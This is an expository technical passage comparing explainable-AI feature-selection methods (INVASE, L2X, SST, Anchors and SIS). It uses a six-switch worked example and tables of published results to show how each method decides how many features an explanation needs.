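Training the selector is harder. Its expected cost is a sum over all $2^d$ selections, so it has to be estimated from samples. But a sampled selection consists of zeros and ones, and a slight change in $p_i$ usually leaves it unchanged. As *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) explains, this stops gradients from flowing back from the predictor to the selector. L2X gets around the obstacle by smoothing the choice. INVASE keeps hard choices and uses a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. With $c(s) = \hat{l}(x,s) + \lambda|s|$, it rests on the identity

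$$\nabla \sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\,c(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[c(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side requires the loss of each sampled selection but not the derivative of that loss with respect to the selection. If the selector represents each probability as log-odds, the derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to the log-odds of feature $i$ is $s_i - p_i$. Every sample with a positive loss makes its selection less likely, but the reduction is smaller when the loss is lower, so over many samples low-loss selections become more likely.

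Learning this way is noisy, and the baseline reduces the noise. When labels are partly random, even a predictor with all the features makes errors, and subtracting the baseline's loss removes much of that unavoidable error. The baseline's loss does not depend on $s$, so the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. In reinforcement learning, this arrangement is called actor-critic, with the selector as the actor and the predictor as the critic that evaluates each selection. Training updates the three networks in turn until they converge.

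### Two features for A and three for B

In the six-feature example, the model gives its answer with probability 1, so the KL term for a yes output is $-\ln P(\text{yes} \mid x_S)$. The table gives the losses for instances A (all switches on) and B (only 4, 5 and 6 on), assuming exact conditional probabilities.

| Instance | Selected | Probability of yes | KL term | Total cost | Cost at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
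| A | none | 29/64 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| A | {2} | 25/32 | 0.247 | 0.247 + λ | 0.447 |
| A | {1,2} or {2,3} | 1 | 0 | 2λ | 0.400 |
| A | {4,5,6} | 1 | 0 | 3λ | 0.600 |
| B | none | 29/64 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| B | one of 4, 5, 6 | 17/32 | 0.633 | 0.633 + λ | 0.833 |
| B | two of 4, 5, 6 | 11/16 | 0.375 | 0.375 + 2λ | 0.775 |
| B | {4,5,6} | 1 | 0 | 3λ | 0.600 |

For A, a sufficient pair has a lower objective value than feature 2 alone when $2\lambda < 0.247 + \lambda$, so the pair is the better choice for λ below about 0.247. Feature 2 alone has a lower value than the empty selection when $0.247 + \lambda < 0.792$, so it is the best choice for λ between about 0.247 and 0.545. Above that, the best selection is empty.

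For B, selecting all three features gives a lower objective than selecting none when $3\lambda < 0.792$, or λ below about 0.264. Above that value, the best selection is empty. Selecting only one or two features is never best, because each added feature lowers the KL term by more than the one before it: 0.159 for the first, 0.258 for the second and 0.375 for the third.

At λ = 0.2, INVASE therefore selects two features for A and three for B. These are the right sizes, and no single value of $k$ gives both.

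### Choosing λ instead of k

The user still has to choose λ, whose meaning is less obvious than that of $k$. For a model with definite answers, adding $m$ features lowers the total loss only if it multiplies the probability of the model's output by more than $e^{\lambda m}$. At λ = 0.2, one extra feature has to raise that probability by at least 22 per cent of its current value.

This also limits the size of a subset. Selecting no features gives a loss of $\ln(1/P(y))$, where $P(y)$ is the share of inputs with output $y$, so the best subset never has more than $\ln(1/P(y))/\lambda$ features. If a sentiment model labels half of all reviews positive, a positive review can have a ten-word subset only if λ is at most 0.069. An output that occurs once in a hundred inputs can have a subset more than six times as large at the same λ. The size of an INVASE subset therefore depends partly on how rare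 the prediction is, which matters when comparing explanations of common and rare labels.

A value of λ that suits two instances may not suit the others. In the version of B with switch 2 also on, the penalized loss at λ = 0.2 is 0.600 for {4,5,6} and 0.447 for {2}. INVASE therefore selects only feature 2, which played no part in this yes. L2X makes the same error with $k = 1$.

At λ = 0.2, an ideal INVASE finds a sufficient subset for 28 of the 29 inputs with the output yes, but for none of the 35 with the output no. When switch 2 is off, selecting it raises the probability of the output no to 7/8. Selecting a second feature, such as switch 4 if it is also off, would make that output certain, but it would lower the KL term by only 0.134, less than the penalty of 0.2 for adding a feature.

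All of these errors disappear when λ is below about 0.123. An ideal INVASE then returns a smallest sufficient subset for each of the 64 inputs, which is an advantage over a fixed size. But users have to find the right λ without a list of the correct subsets. A very small λ is also risky with trained networks, because errors in the estimated divergence can then outweigh the penalty for a useless feature.

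The size of the subset does not show which of these cases has occurred, because a single selected feature can mean either that one was enough or that the penalty for selecting more was too high. Zhong and Zhang address a related gap by having the predictor output a variance with each prediction. They tested this on 569 breast cancer records with 30 features each, assuming that a doctor who is always right could correct the cases with the highest variance. Correcting about 20 per cent of the test cases removed almost all the error, whereas nearly all the cases had to be corrected when they were chosen at random. However, the variance measures doubt about the label, and a low value does not guarantee that the subset is sufficient for an existing model.

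### Why only one subset comes out

Instance A has three minimal sufficient subsets, and INVASE shows at most one. Once {1,2} has brought the KL term to zero, adding feature 3 would reveal the second pair but increase the penalty by λ. The penalty for {4,5,6} is λ higher than for either pair, so an ideal INVASE never selects it for A, for any positive λ.

The two pairs have the same loss. L2X's objective lets the explainer divide its probability between equally good subsets, but doing this in INVASE raises the loss because the selector draws each feature independently. Suppose the selector always picks feature 2 and picks features 1 and 3 with probability one half each. It then picks exactly one of features 1 and 3 half the time, both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. At λ = 0.2 the average loss is 0.462, compared with 0.400 for always choosing the same pair. Once training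 has moved the selector somewhat towards one pair, the gradient moves it further in that direction. Another training run could end with the other pair.

*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) drops the assumption of independent draws. It uses a Gaussian copula, which adds correlations between random variables without changing the distribution of each one. It also replaces the policy gradient with a smooth approximation of each on/off choice. With a strong negative correlation between features 1 and 3, such a selector could in principle draw exactly one of them every time, and repeated draws would show both pairs. But the method is meant to avoid redundant features, and it still outputs a single subset per draw.

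### Experiments in which the number of relevant features varies

INVASE's synthetic tests extend the "switch" idea from the L2X experiments. Each input has 11 features drawn independently from normal distributions, and the sign of feature 11 determines which of two formulas generates the label. In the first task, the label depends on either the product of features 1 and 2 or the squares of features 3 to 6. Counting feature 11, three features are relevant for some inputs and five for others. The second task also has either three or five relevant features. In the third, each formula uses four features, so five are always relevant.

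*Toward Causal-Aware RL* (Sun and Wang, 2022) lists the results that INVASE's developers reported and those from Sun and Wang's reimplementation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) reran L2X on tasks of this kind, with $k$ set to 4, 4 and 5. In each cell below, the first number is the true-positive rate (the percentage of relevant features that the method selected), and the second is the false-discovery rate (the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant).

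| Relevant features | INVASE, original | INVASE, Sun and Wang's run | L2X, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 (first task) | 99.8 / 10.3 | 98.6 / 1.6 | 78.5 / 22.0 |
| 3 or 5 (second task) | 84.8 / 1.1 | 82.1 / 1.0 | 81.1 / 20.2 |
| always 5 (third task) | 90.1 / 7.4 | 92.3 / 1.7 | 81.0 / 19.0 |

INVASE performs better on every task, although the L2X figures come from a separate experiment, so small differences are weak evidence. The methods differ most clearly in how many irrelevant features they select. On the second task, INVASE found only slightly more of the relevant features than L2X did, but almost everything it selected was relevant.

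The fixed size explains only part of L2X's poorer results. With $k = 4$, even a perfect ranking would include one irrelevant feature when three are relevant and miss one when five are, for an average true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-discovery rate of 12.5 per cent. L2X did considerably worse than these rates on the first two tasks. On the third, where $k = 5$ was the right size, it still missed about a fifth of the relevant features.

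One cause is feature 11, which L2X selected for only 24, 31 and 62 per cent of inputs on the three tasks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that INVASE also tends to omit it. The paper attributes this to encoding, in which the predictor can already determine which formula applies from which other features were selected.

The tests also differ slightly from a test of sufficiency, because they count a feature as relevant whenever the formula uses it. Under the formula that uses squares, for example, a value of 3 for feature 3 is enough to make the label at least 99 per cent certain, and features 4 to 6 hardly matter. A selector that left them out would have a lower true-positive rate, even though its subset would explain that instance better. The results show that INVASE can adapt to whichever formula applies, but not that it finds the smallest subset for each input.

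### Getting stuck on an empty selection

INVASE performed worse with 89 irrelevant features added, for 100 in total. On the second task, the originally reported true-positive rate was 73.2 per cent and the false-discovery rate was 23.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 and 37.9 per cent in Sun and Wang's run. On the third task in their run, INVASE still found 90.1 per cent of the relevant features, but 43.7 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant.

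Sun and Wang attribute part of the difficulty to exploration. When λ is large, INVASE tends to discard every feature, including the useful ones. Instance B shows how this can happen even when λ is low enough for {4,5,6} to be the best choice. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the selector already ignores switches 1 to 3. If it rarely picks 4, 5 or 6, adding one of them usually means adding it to an empty selection, which reduces the prediction loss by 0.159 but adds a penalty of 0.2. The gradient therefore lowers all three probabilities. If the three probabilities are equal, the gradient raises them only when they are above about 0.20. Starting below that level, the selector ends with an empty selection and a total loss of 0.792, although {4,5,6} would give 0.600.

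IC-INVASE addresses this by changing the penalty during training. It raises λ gradually from zero, so that the selector can find useful combinations before the penalty pushes it to select fewer features. For B, each of the three features reduces the loss by 0.375 once the other two are selected, so the selector keeps all three when λ reaches 0.2. IC-INVASE also penalizes any departure from a target proportion of selected features, which starts at half and falls to zero. On the second task with 100 features, it raised the true-positive rate to 91.9 per cent and cut the false-discovery rate to 8.1 per cent.

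The results still depended on the final λ. On the second task with 11 features, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced the true-positive rate from 99.3 to 96.8 per cent and the false-discovery rate from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent.

### Later methods with a variable size

Later work still compares other methods with INVASE. *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks* says that INVASE preserves the spatial layout of an input, and considers this its main advantage over L2X. It also judges TabNet and LSPIN, two newer methods that select features for each sample, to be less accurate than INVASE and L2X and to require too much computation for very large datasets.

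*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) introduces SUWR, which changes how the selection stops. SUWR reveals an instance's features in steps. At each step, a network gives a probability of stopping and, if the process continues, chooses which features to reveal next. Both decisions depend only on the values revealed so far, which prevents encoding.

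The restriction can make subsets larger. SUWR chooses its first feature before any of the instance is revealed. Suppose it starts with feature 2 and continues until the output is certain. For A, it needs only one more feature, either 1 or 3. For B, feature 2 is off, so SUWR must also reveal 4, 5 and 6 and returns four features where three are sufficient. INVASE's selector takes the whole instance as input, so it can leave feature 2 out.

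In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt select meaningful image regions instead of single pixels and determine for each image how much to keep.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a classifier to produce its own explanations. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), adds a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The subset contains the features whose numbers reach a threshold (0.5 in the image experiments). During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside the subset masked. The loss combines the error of the ordinary prediction, a measure of how poorly the masked input reproduces that prediction, and a penalty on the size of the second output. As in INVASE, a coefficient on the penalty sets the trade-off for the whole dataset, but the subset size can vary between instances.

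Unlike INVASE, SST tests the subset on the same network that makes the prediction. Training can use a fixed mask, random values or an attack that searches for small changes to the unselected features that would alter the output. The table shows results on three image datasets, using the attack to test each subset. In each cell, the first number is the average subset size as a percentage of the input, and the second is the percentage of subsets that passed.

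| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 | 20.9 / 86.5 | 20.3 / 88.9 |
| SIS | 2.4 / 98.1 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 0.2 / 77.3 |
| SST | 1.4 / 99.3 | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.5 / 80.9 |

SST did best on both measures only on the digits. On ImageNet, Anchors' subsets passed more often but were more than 40 times as large as SST's. SST was clearly faster, taking about a ten-thousandth of a second to explain an ImageNet prediction, compared with roughly two minutes for Anchors and more than four minutes for SIS. However, classification accuracy with SST fell by 4.7 per cent on ImageNet and 1.96 per cent on CIFAR-10, though it rose slightly on the digits.

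The comparison favors SST because its classifier was trained to pass the test, whereas Anchors and SIS explained ordinary classifiers. SST cannot explain a model that has already been trained. The attack could change each unselected pixel by only 0.12 at most, so some predictions would probably have survived with very few pixels held fixed.

On IMDB film reviews with a fixed mask token, SST kept 29 per cent of the input on average, and 98.05 per cent of its subsets passed. SIS kept 23 per cent of the input, and 97.89 per cent of its subsets passed. The gap was much larger on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where 96 per cent of SST's subsets passed, compared with 49 per cent for SIS. But SST kept 39 per cent of the input, three times as much as SIS.

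The type of masking had a very large effect on subset size. On the digits, the average subset was 0.65 per cent of the image when training used random values, 1.42 per cent with the attack and 23.69 per cent when it set the other pixels to zero. As Bassan and colleagues reduced the coefficient of the size penalty towards zero, the subsets grew to half the image. They think this happened because about half of the randomly initialized outputs started above the threshold of 0.5 and, with so small a penalty, training did little to move them.

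## Anchors and a subset size set by a precision requirement

Anchors has the user state how reliable an explanation must be, instead of using a fixed size $k$ or a size penalty $\lambda$. It then searches for a rule that meets this standard and applies to as many inputs as possible. The number of conditions in the rule depends on the prediction.

### Precision and coverage

An anchor is a rule whose conditions all hold for the instance, such as "the review contains *not* and *bad*". Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of perturbed inputs, and let $\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ be the same distribution restricted to inputs $z$ that satisfy the rule $A$. Ribeiro and colleagues define the precision of $A$ as the share of these inputs that get the same prediction as the instance $x$:

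$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\right].$$

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least $\tau$. This is the probabilistic test of sufficiency with $\tau$ as the required share. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls a set of features that passes such a test a $\delta$-relevant set, and notes that the probability is often called precision. An anchor's conditions can be looser than a subset's, because a condition on a continuous feature specifies a range, such as an age between 28 and 37, rather than an exact value.

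Coverage is the probability that the rule applies to a random input:

$$\text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z)}\left[A(z)\right],$$

where $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Adding a condition can only lower it. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough:

$$\max_A\ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to } P\left(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

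The outer probability is needed because the search has to estimate precision from samples. The user tolerates a share $1 - \tau$ of exceptions, and $\delta$ is the maximum risk that the anchor's true precision is below $\tau$. If $1 - \tau$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, an anchor may be wrong for one input in 20, and the risk that its true precision is below 0.95 is at most one in 20.

In a model of Lending Club loans, the length of the anchor varied between applicants. For one applicant, a credit score of at most 649 was enough for the prediction "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000.

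### The search

The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input. In each round it extends the current rule with each of the instance's remaining conditions in turn, estimates each candidate's precision, and continues with the best.

Estimating a rule's precision requires querying the model, and testing all candidates equally would waste many queries on poor rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. Each pull draws a perturbed input that satisfies the rule, and the reward is 1 if the model's prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes.

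KL-LUCB, a 2013 bandit algorithm, keeps a confidence interval for the precision of each candidate rule. At each step it draws one more sample for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit exceeds the first rule's lower limit by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then chooses the first rule, whose precision is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

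The best candidate in a round may still have a precision below $\tau$, so the search keeps sampling it until its whole confidence interval is above or below $\tau$. A rule with a true precision of 0.95 has about a 5 per cent chance of keeping the prediction on 59 samples in a row, so even a perfect rule needs roughly that many samples to show with 95 per cent confidence that its precision is above 0.95. A rule with a precision very close to $\tau$ needs far more samples.

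A search that keeps only one candidate rule at a time cannot undo a bad early choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the $B$ most precise candidates after each round. A candidate that passes the precision test replaces the best anchor so far if its coverage is higher. The search also drops every candidate whose coverage is no higher than the best anchor's, since adding conditions cannot raise coverage. It ends when no candidates are left.

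The published settings are $\tau = 0.95$, $B = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Ribeiro and colleagues call these values reasonable and leave analysis of their effects to future work. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Even a beam of ten can miss a good rule when no single condition helps. Suppose a model with 100 on/off features predicts yes when two particular features have the same value, and the other 98 have no effect. Every one-condition rule then has a precision of one half, so sampling noise determines which ten the search keeps after the first round. There is an 81 per cent chance that they include neither of the two relevant features, in which case any rule the search later builds from them has at least one useless condition.

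The search may find several valid anchors, but it returns only one and does not report how many others it found. *ReasonX* (2026), which compares Anchors with its own rule-based method, confirms that Anchors always returns one rule per instance. That rule may not meet the precision requirement $\tau$. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes Anchors, sorting numerical features into ranges can make $\tau$ unreachable, and the library then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that fall short.

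### One, two or three conditions

In the six-feature example, perturbing an input means randomly setting each switch that the rule leaves out to on or off, with equal probability. A rule for the output "yes" therefore has the same precision for every instance that satisfies the rule.

| Switches that the rule requires to be on | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29/64 | 1 |
| {2} | 25/32 | 1/2 |
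| {4,5} | 11/16 | 1/4 |
| {2,4} | 13/16 | 1/4 |
| {1,2} or {2,3} | 1 | 1/4 |
| {4,5,6} | 1 | 1/8 |

The rule "2 is on" has a precision of 0.78 for instance A, which has all six switches on. At $\tau = 0.75$, Anchors accepts this rule and stops searching because every longer rule has lower coverage. By contrast, switch 2 alone is not enough under the off mask.

At $\tau = 0.95$, A needs {1,2} or {2,3}. The two pairs have equal coverage, so which one the user sees depends on small errors in the estimated coverage or on the order of the search. The search never builds {4,5,6}, because once it has a pair with coverage 1/4, it rejects all rules with three conditions.

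At $\tau = 0.8$, {2,4} is also a valid anchor for A, and it ties with {1,2} and {2,3} because Anchors maximizes coverage, not precision. A user could therefore receive a rule that includes switch 4, although adding switch 4 to switch 2 raises precision by only three percentage points.

Instance B, with only switches 4, 5 and 6 on, gets the anchor {4,5,6} whether the required precision is 0.75 or 0.95. At 0.95, an exact search would return a smallest sufficient subset for each of the 64 inputs. INVASE can do this too, but only if the user finds a small enough $\lambda$, whereas the user can choose 0.95 without knowing anything about the model.

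A beam helps with the version of B that also has switch 2 on, where the output is yes only because of switches 4, 5 and 6. At $\tau = 0.95$, a search that keeps only one rule at each step starts with switch 2, the most precise single condition, and has to add 4, 5 and 6 one by one before the rule is precise enough. It therefore returns four conditions, including the useless switch 2. A beam of ten also keeps {4} and then {4,5}, so it finds {4,5,6}. But at $\tau = 0.75$, Anchors stops at {2} and makes the same error as L2X with $k = 1$ and INVASE with $\lambda = 0.2$.

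### Precision on three datasets

In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets, on income (adult), rearrest after release from prison (recidivism) and loans (lending). They computed an explanation for each instance in a validation set and applied it to a separate test set, as a user might. They did the same with LIME for two simulated users. The first applied LIME's linear weights to every new input, and the second applied them only when they yielded a probability above a threshold. They tuned this threshold on the test set, which a real user could not do, so that LIME matched the precision of Anchors.

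| Dataset and model | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME applied always | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
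| Recidivism, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The average precision of the anchors was above the required 95 per cent in seven of the nine cases and close to it in the other two. LIME had wider coverage in five cases, so the main advantage of Anchors is that users can see from the rule when it applies.

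These averages allow many exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used a formal solver to check whether anchors for boosted trees were sufficient under the strict test. The failure rate was 99.4 per cent on recidivism, 80.5 per cent on adult, 3.0 per cent on lending, and 84.4 and 99.7 per cent on two other datasets. LIME's explanations failed less often than anchors on four of the five datasets.

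*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) treats such failures as a refutation, because the 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". The objection is valid against that description but not against the formal definition, which allows one exception in 20. A single unusual combination of values is enough to fail the strict test, even if no real person has it. An anchor is still not enough for a user who needs a guarantee.

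Evidence that uses the probabilistic test is more damaging. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors at its default threshold on decision trees, where the features used for each prediction are visible. The anchors were neither precise nor short, whether the other features came from the data or from a uniform distribution. They often included features that the tree had not used for the instance. On one dataset, less than 20 per cent of an explanation overlapped with the tree's path. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), which finds rules with a constraint solver, also reports lower precision errors than Anchors in comparisons across rule sizes. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from the approximate search, not the definition.

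Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the 2018 tabular experiments with four models per dataset and found such conflicts in all 12 cases. Between 0.25 and 9.38 per cent of pairs of anchors with different predictions could apply to the same input.

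That percentage counts pairs of rules, and the inputs on which they conflict may be rare. Any input that satisfies both rules in a conflicting pair is an exception to at least one of them. If both rules have a true precision of 0.95, their overlap covers at most 5 per cent of the sum of their coverages. Two conflicting anchors that each apply to 10 per cent of inputs can therefore overlap on at most 1 per cent of all inputs.

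### Length and the decision boundary

The anchors in the 2018 user study had between one and five conditions. But the anchor had nine conditions for one person in the adult dataset, whom the model placed in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57. It fixed the person's country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age range, sex, education and occupation, and left three of the 12 listed features free. Almost any change to this instance would have changed the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that users learn little from such an anchor except that the instance is near a decision boundary, and that a linear explanation may be preferable.

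This suggests that an anchor's length measures how close the boundary is. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) provide a fairly direct test in *A Sea of Words*, a theoretical and experimental study of Anchors for text. They trained linear classifiers on reviews and then shifted the intercept, which moves the boundary towards a positive review without changing any word's weight. As the prediction became harder to maintain, Anchors needed more words.

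In the six-feature example, one can measure an input's distance to the boundary as the smallest number of switches that must change to change the output. This distance is two for A (for example, switches 2 and 4) and one for B, which has the longer anchor. All 12 inputs whose anchors have three conditions at $\tau = 0.95$ are one switch from the boundary, but so are 45 of the 52 inputs whose anchors have two. In this model, a long anchor therefore reliably indicates that the boundary is close, but a short one is hardly any evidence that it is far away.

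In other models, an anchor can be long because the prediction it explains is rare. Precision times coverage is the probability that a random input both satisfies the rule and gets the same prediction, so it cannot exceed the overall frequency of that prediction. If a model gives a label to 1 per cent of inputs, an anchor for that label with a precision of 0.95 can cover at most 1.05 per cent of inputs. If each condition halves the coverage, the anchor must have at least seven conditions, even for an instance far from any decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues also name rare classes as a cause of overly specific anchors.

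The opposite happens with common labels. If a model approves 96 per cent of loans, the empty rule is a valid anchor for every approval at $\tau = 0.95$, including the borderline ones. Alibi's documentation warns of this for imbalanced datasets.

Over 100 test instances, *ReasonX* found that anchors became longer and covered fewer inputs as the required precision $\tau$ rose. Anchor length is therefore informative about the boundary only in comparisons between anchors for the same label, with the same $\tau$ and the same kind of perturbation.

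### Different anchors for the same instance

Anchors relies on random samples, so repeated runs can give different explanations. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) observed this in existing explainers and attributed it to the random way they generate data.

Lopardo and colleagues investigated the causes by analyzing an idealized version of Anchors, which checks every possible subset of words and selects the shortest one that is precise enough, breaking ties by highest precision. The official code also minimizes length instead of maximizing coverage, because measuring coverage requires a collection of documents that the user may not have. But it searches approximately and does not break ties by precision.

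The idealized version of Anchors provably never includes a word that the model ignores, but the official code has no such guarantee. In one test, a logistic model gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, yet "indie" appeared in four of the anchors from 100 runs of the code on one review. A user who saw one of those four anchors would have wrongly concluded that the word mattered.

For linear classifiers, the theory predicts that an anchor consists of the words with the largest weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. Lopardo and colleagues compared this prediction with the anchors returned by the official code on three sets of positively classified reviews, running the code ten times on each review. The table gives the average overlap for a logistic model, which is the number of words in both the predicted and returned anchors divided by the number in either.

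| Reviews | All positive predictions | Predictions with confidence below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The overlap was much lower when the set included predictions the model was confident in. For such predictions, many small groups of words leave the prediction unchanged 95 per cent of the time, and the code in effect picks one at random. Anchors is therefore least stable on the easiest predictions, where users have the least reason to expect instability.

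The instability is not universal. In a test with a ten-layer neural network on restaurant reviews, the overlap was the same in all ten runs for half of the reviews. The restaurant reviews average 11 words, while the Yelp reviews average 133. The overlap between the official code and a version that checked every subset was 0.68 to 0.75 for three kinds of model on the Yelp reviews, compared with 0.87 to 0.93 on the restaurant reviews.

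Repeated runs also don't find every alternative. Lopardo and colleagues built classifiers that output yes if either of two word conditions holds, and chose reviews that satisfied both. In 100 runs per review, Anchors always returned the shorter condition. Similarly, no number of runs at $\tau = 0.95$ would reveal {4,5,6} as a reason for A's output, unless a sampling error made the search miss both pairs.

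### Dependence on the perturbation distribution

Precision is relative to the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes as closely related to the one LIME uses. For text, the method in the 2018 paper replaces words with similar ones. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official code instead gives each word outside the anchor a one-half probability of being replaced by a fixed token meaning "unknown". Alibi offers both options and a third, which draws replacements from a language model. Two people who run Anchors on the same review may therefore be measuring precision under different distributions.

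The version of B with switches 2, 4, 5 and 6 on shows how much this can matter. If a coin flip sets each free switch, the rule "2 is on" has a precision of 25/32. If perturbation can only turn switches off, as deleting words does, 1 and 3 stay off and the output is yes only when 4, 5 and 6 all stay on. The rule's precision then falls to 1/8, so the misleading anchor {2} is no longer valid at $\tau = 0.75$.

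Because the official code replaces each occurrence of a word separately, repeating a word can remove it from the explanation. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, at least one copy survives with probability 15/16, or 0.94, which is below the threshold of 0.95, so the anchor has to include the word. With a fifth copy the probability rises to 0.97, and "good" alone is a valid anchor, even though the output still depends on "very" just as much. Lopardo and colleagues proved that repetition has this effect and observed it in 100 runs of the code, with some random variation.

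More realistic replacement words can also change an anchor's length. On 50 restaurant reviews, drawing them from the language model BERT produced longer anchors and took ten times as long, but the chosen words still agreed well with the theory's prediction.

For images, *GANchors* (2019) fills the free regions with a generative model instead of a second picture, so that the perturbed images are closer to the network's training images. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned against using their own image perturbations to compare explanations across images. An image anchor's size therefore depends on how the free regions are filled as well as on the network, and the precision threshold does not correct for this.

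## SIS and collections of non-overlapping subsets

Like Anchors, SIS uses a threshold to determine how many features an explanation needs. The threshold applies to the model's score on one masked input, so SIS draws no random samples. SIS can also return several subsets for the same prediction, as long as they share no features.

### Three criteria for a collection

Let $f(x)$ be a score, such as the probability that a model gives to a class, and let the decision be $f(x) \ge \tau$. As before, $x_S$ keeps the instance's values on $S$, and here a mask replaces the rest. For an instance that reaches the threshold, Carter and colleagues look for subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ with no features in common that meet three criteria:

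1. Each subset reaches the threshold alone: $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$ for every $k$.
2. No subset contains a smaller sufficient one: $f(x_{S'}) < \tau$ for every proper subset $S'$ of every $S_k$.
3. The leftovers fall short: $f(x_R) < \tau$, where $R$ contains all the features outside the collection.

In SIS, $\tau$ is a threshold on the model's score, whereas in Anchors it applies to the share of perturbed inputs that keep the same prediction. If a sentiment model scores a review 0.86 when all but eight words are masked, those eight words meet the threshold at $\tau = 0.85$, regardless of how the model would score the review with other words in place of the masked ones.

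Checking one subset therefore takes one evaluation of the model, but finding a smallest subset is NP-complete for neural networks with rectified-linear units, so SIS uses a greedy search. Bassan and colleagues prove the NP-completeness result in their 2025 paper on SST.

### BackSelect, FindSIS and SIScollection

BackSelect, one of the three parts of the search, ranks the features. It starts with all of them unmasked. In each round, it tries masking each remaining feature in turn, then permanently masks the one whose absence leaves the highest score and places it on top of a stack. It continues until every feature is masked, so the features the model could most easily do without end up at the bottom of the stack.

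FindSIS starts with all features masked and restores them from the top of the stack down. It stops as soon as the score reaches $\tau$ and returns the restored features as a subset.

SIScollection runs these two procedures on all the features to get $S_1$. It then permanently masks $S_1$ and repeats the search on the remaining features, as long as they reach $\tau$ together.

With $p$ features, the first run of BackSelect takes $p + (p-1) + \dots + 1 = p(p+1)/2$ evaluations. Finding $k$ subsets takes on the order of $p^2k$ evaluations. A graphics processor can evaluate all the candidates in a round at once, which reduces the sequential steps to the order of $pk$.

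BackSelect keeps removing features after the score first drops below $\tau$, because the score can recover. Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. The network's score fell below the threshold, then rose back above it as BackSelect removed more pixels. Stopping at the first drop would have given a subset with a score of 0.700, but the full search found a smaller one with a score of 0.704.

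Carter and colleagues work backwards from the full input because some features matter only in combination. In the six-feature example, no single switch produces a yes, so a search that starts with every switch off has no basis for its first choice. It might turn on switch 4, then 1, then 2, and return {1,2,4}, even though 4 is unnecessary. BackSelect avoids this because it tests each feature while the other remaining features are still present.

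### How the threshold affects size and number

The size of a subset is the number of features that FindSIS has to restore. It can differ between instances and between subsets of the same instance. For example, five words might contribute 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 points to a linear score, with a masked word contributing nothing. BackSelect masks the words with the smallest contributions first, so FindSIS restores those with the largest first.

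| Threshold | Subsets returned (points of each word) |
|---|---|
| 4 | {5}, {4}, {3,3} |
| 7 | {5,4}, {3,3,2} |
| 9 | {5,4} |
| 12 | {5,4,3} |

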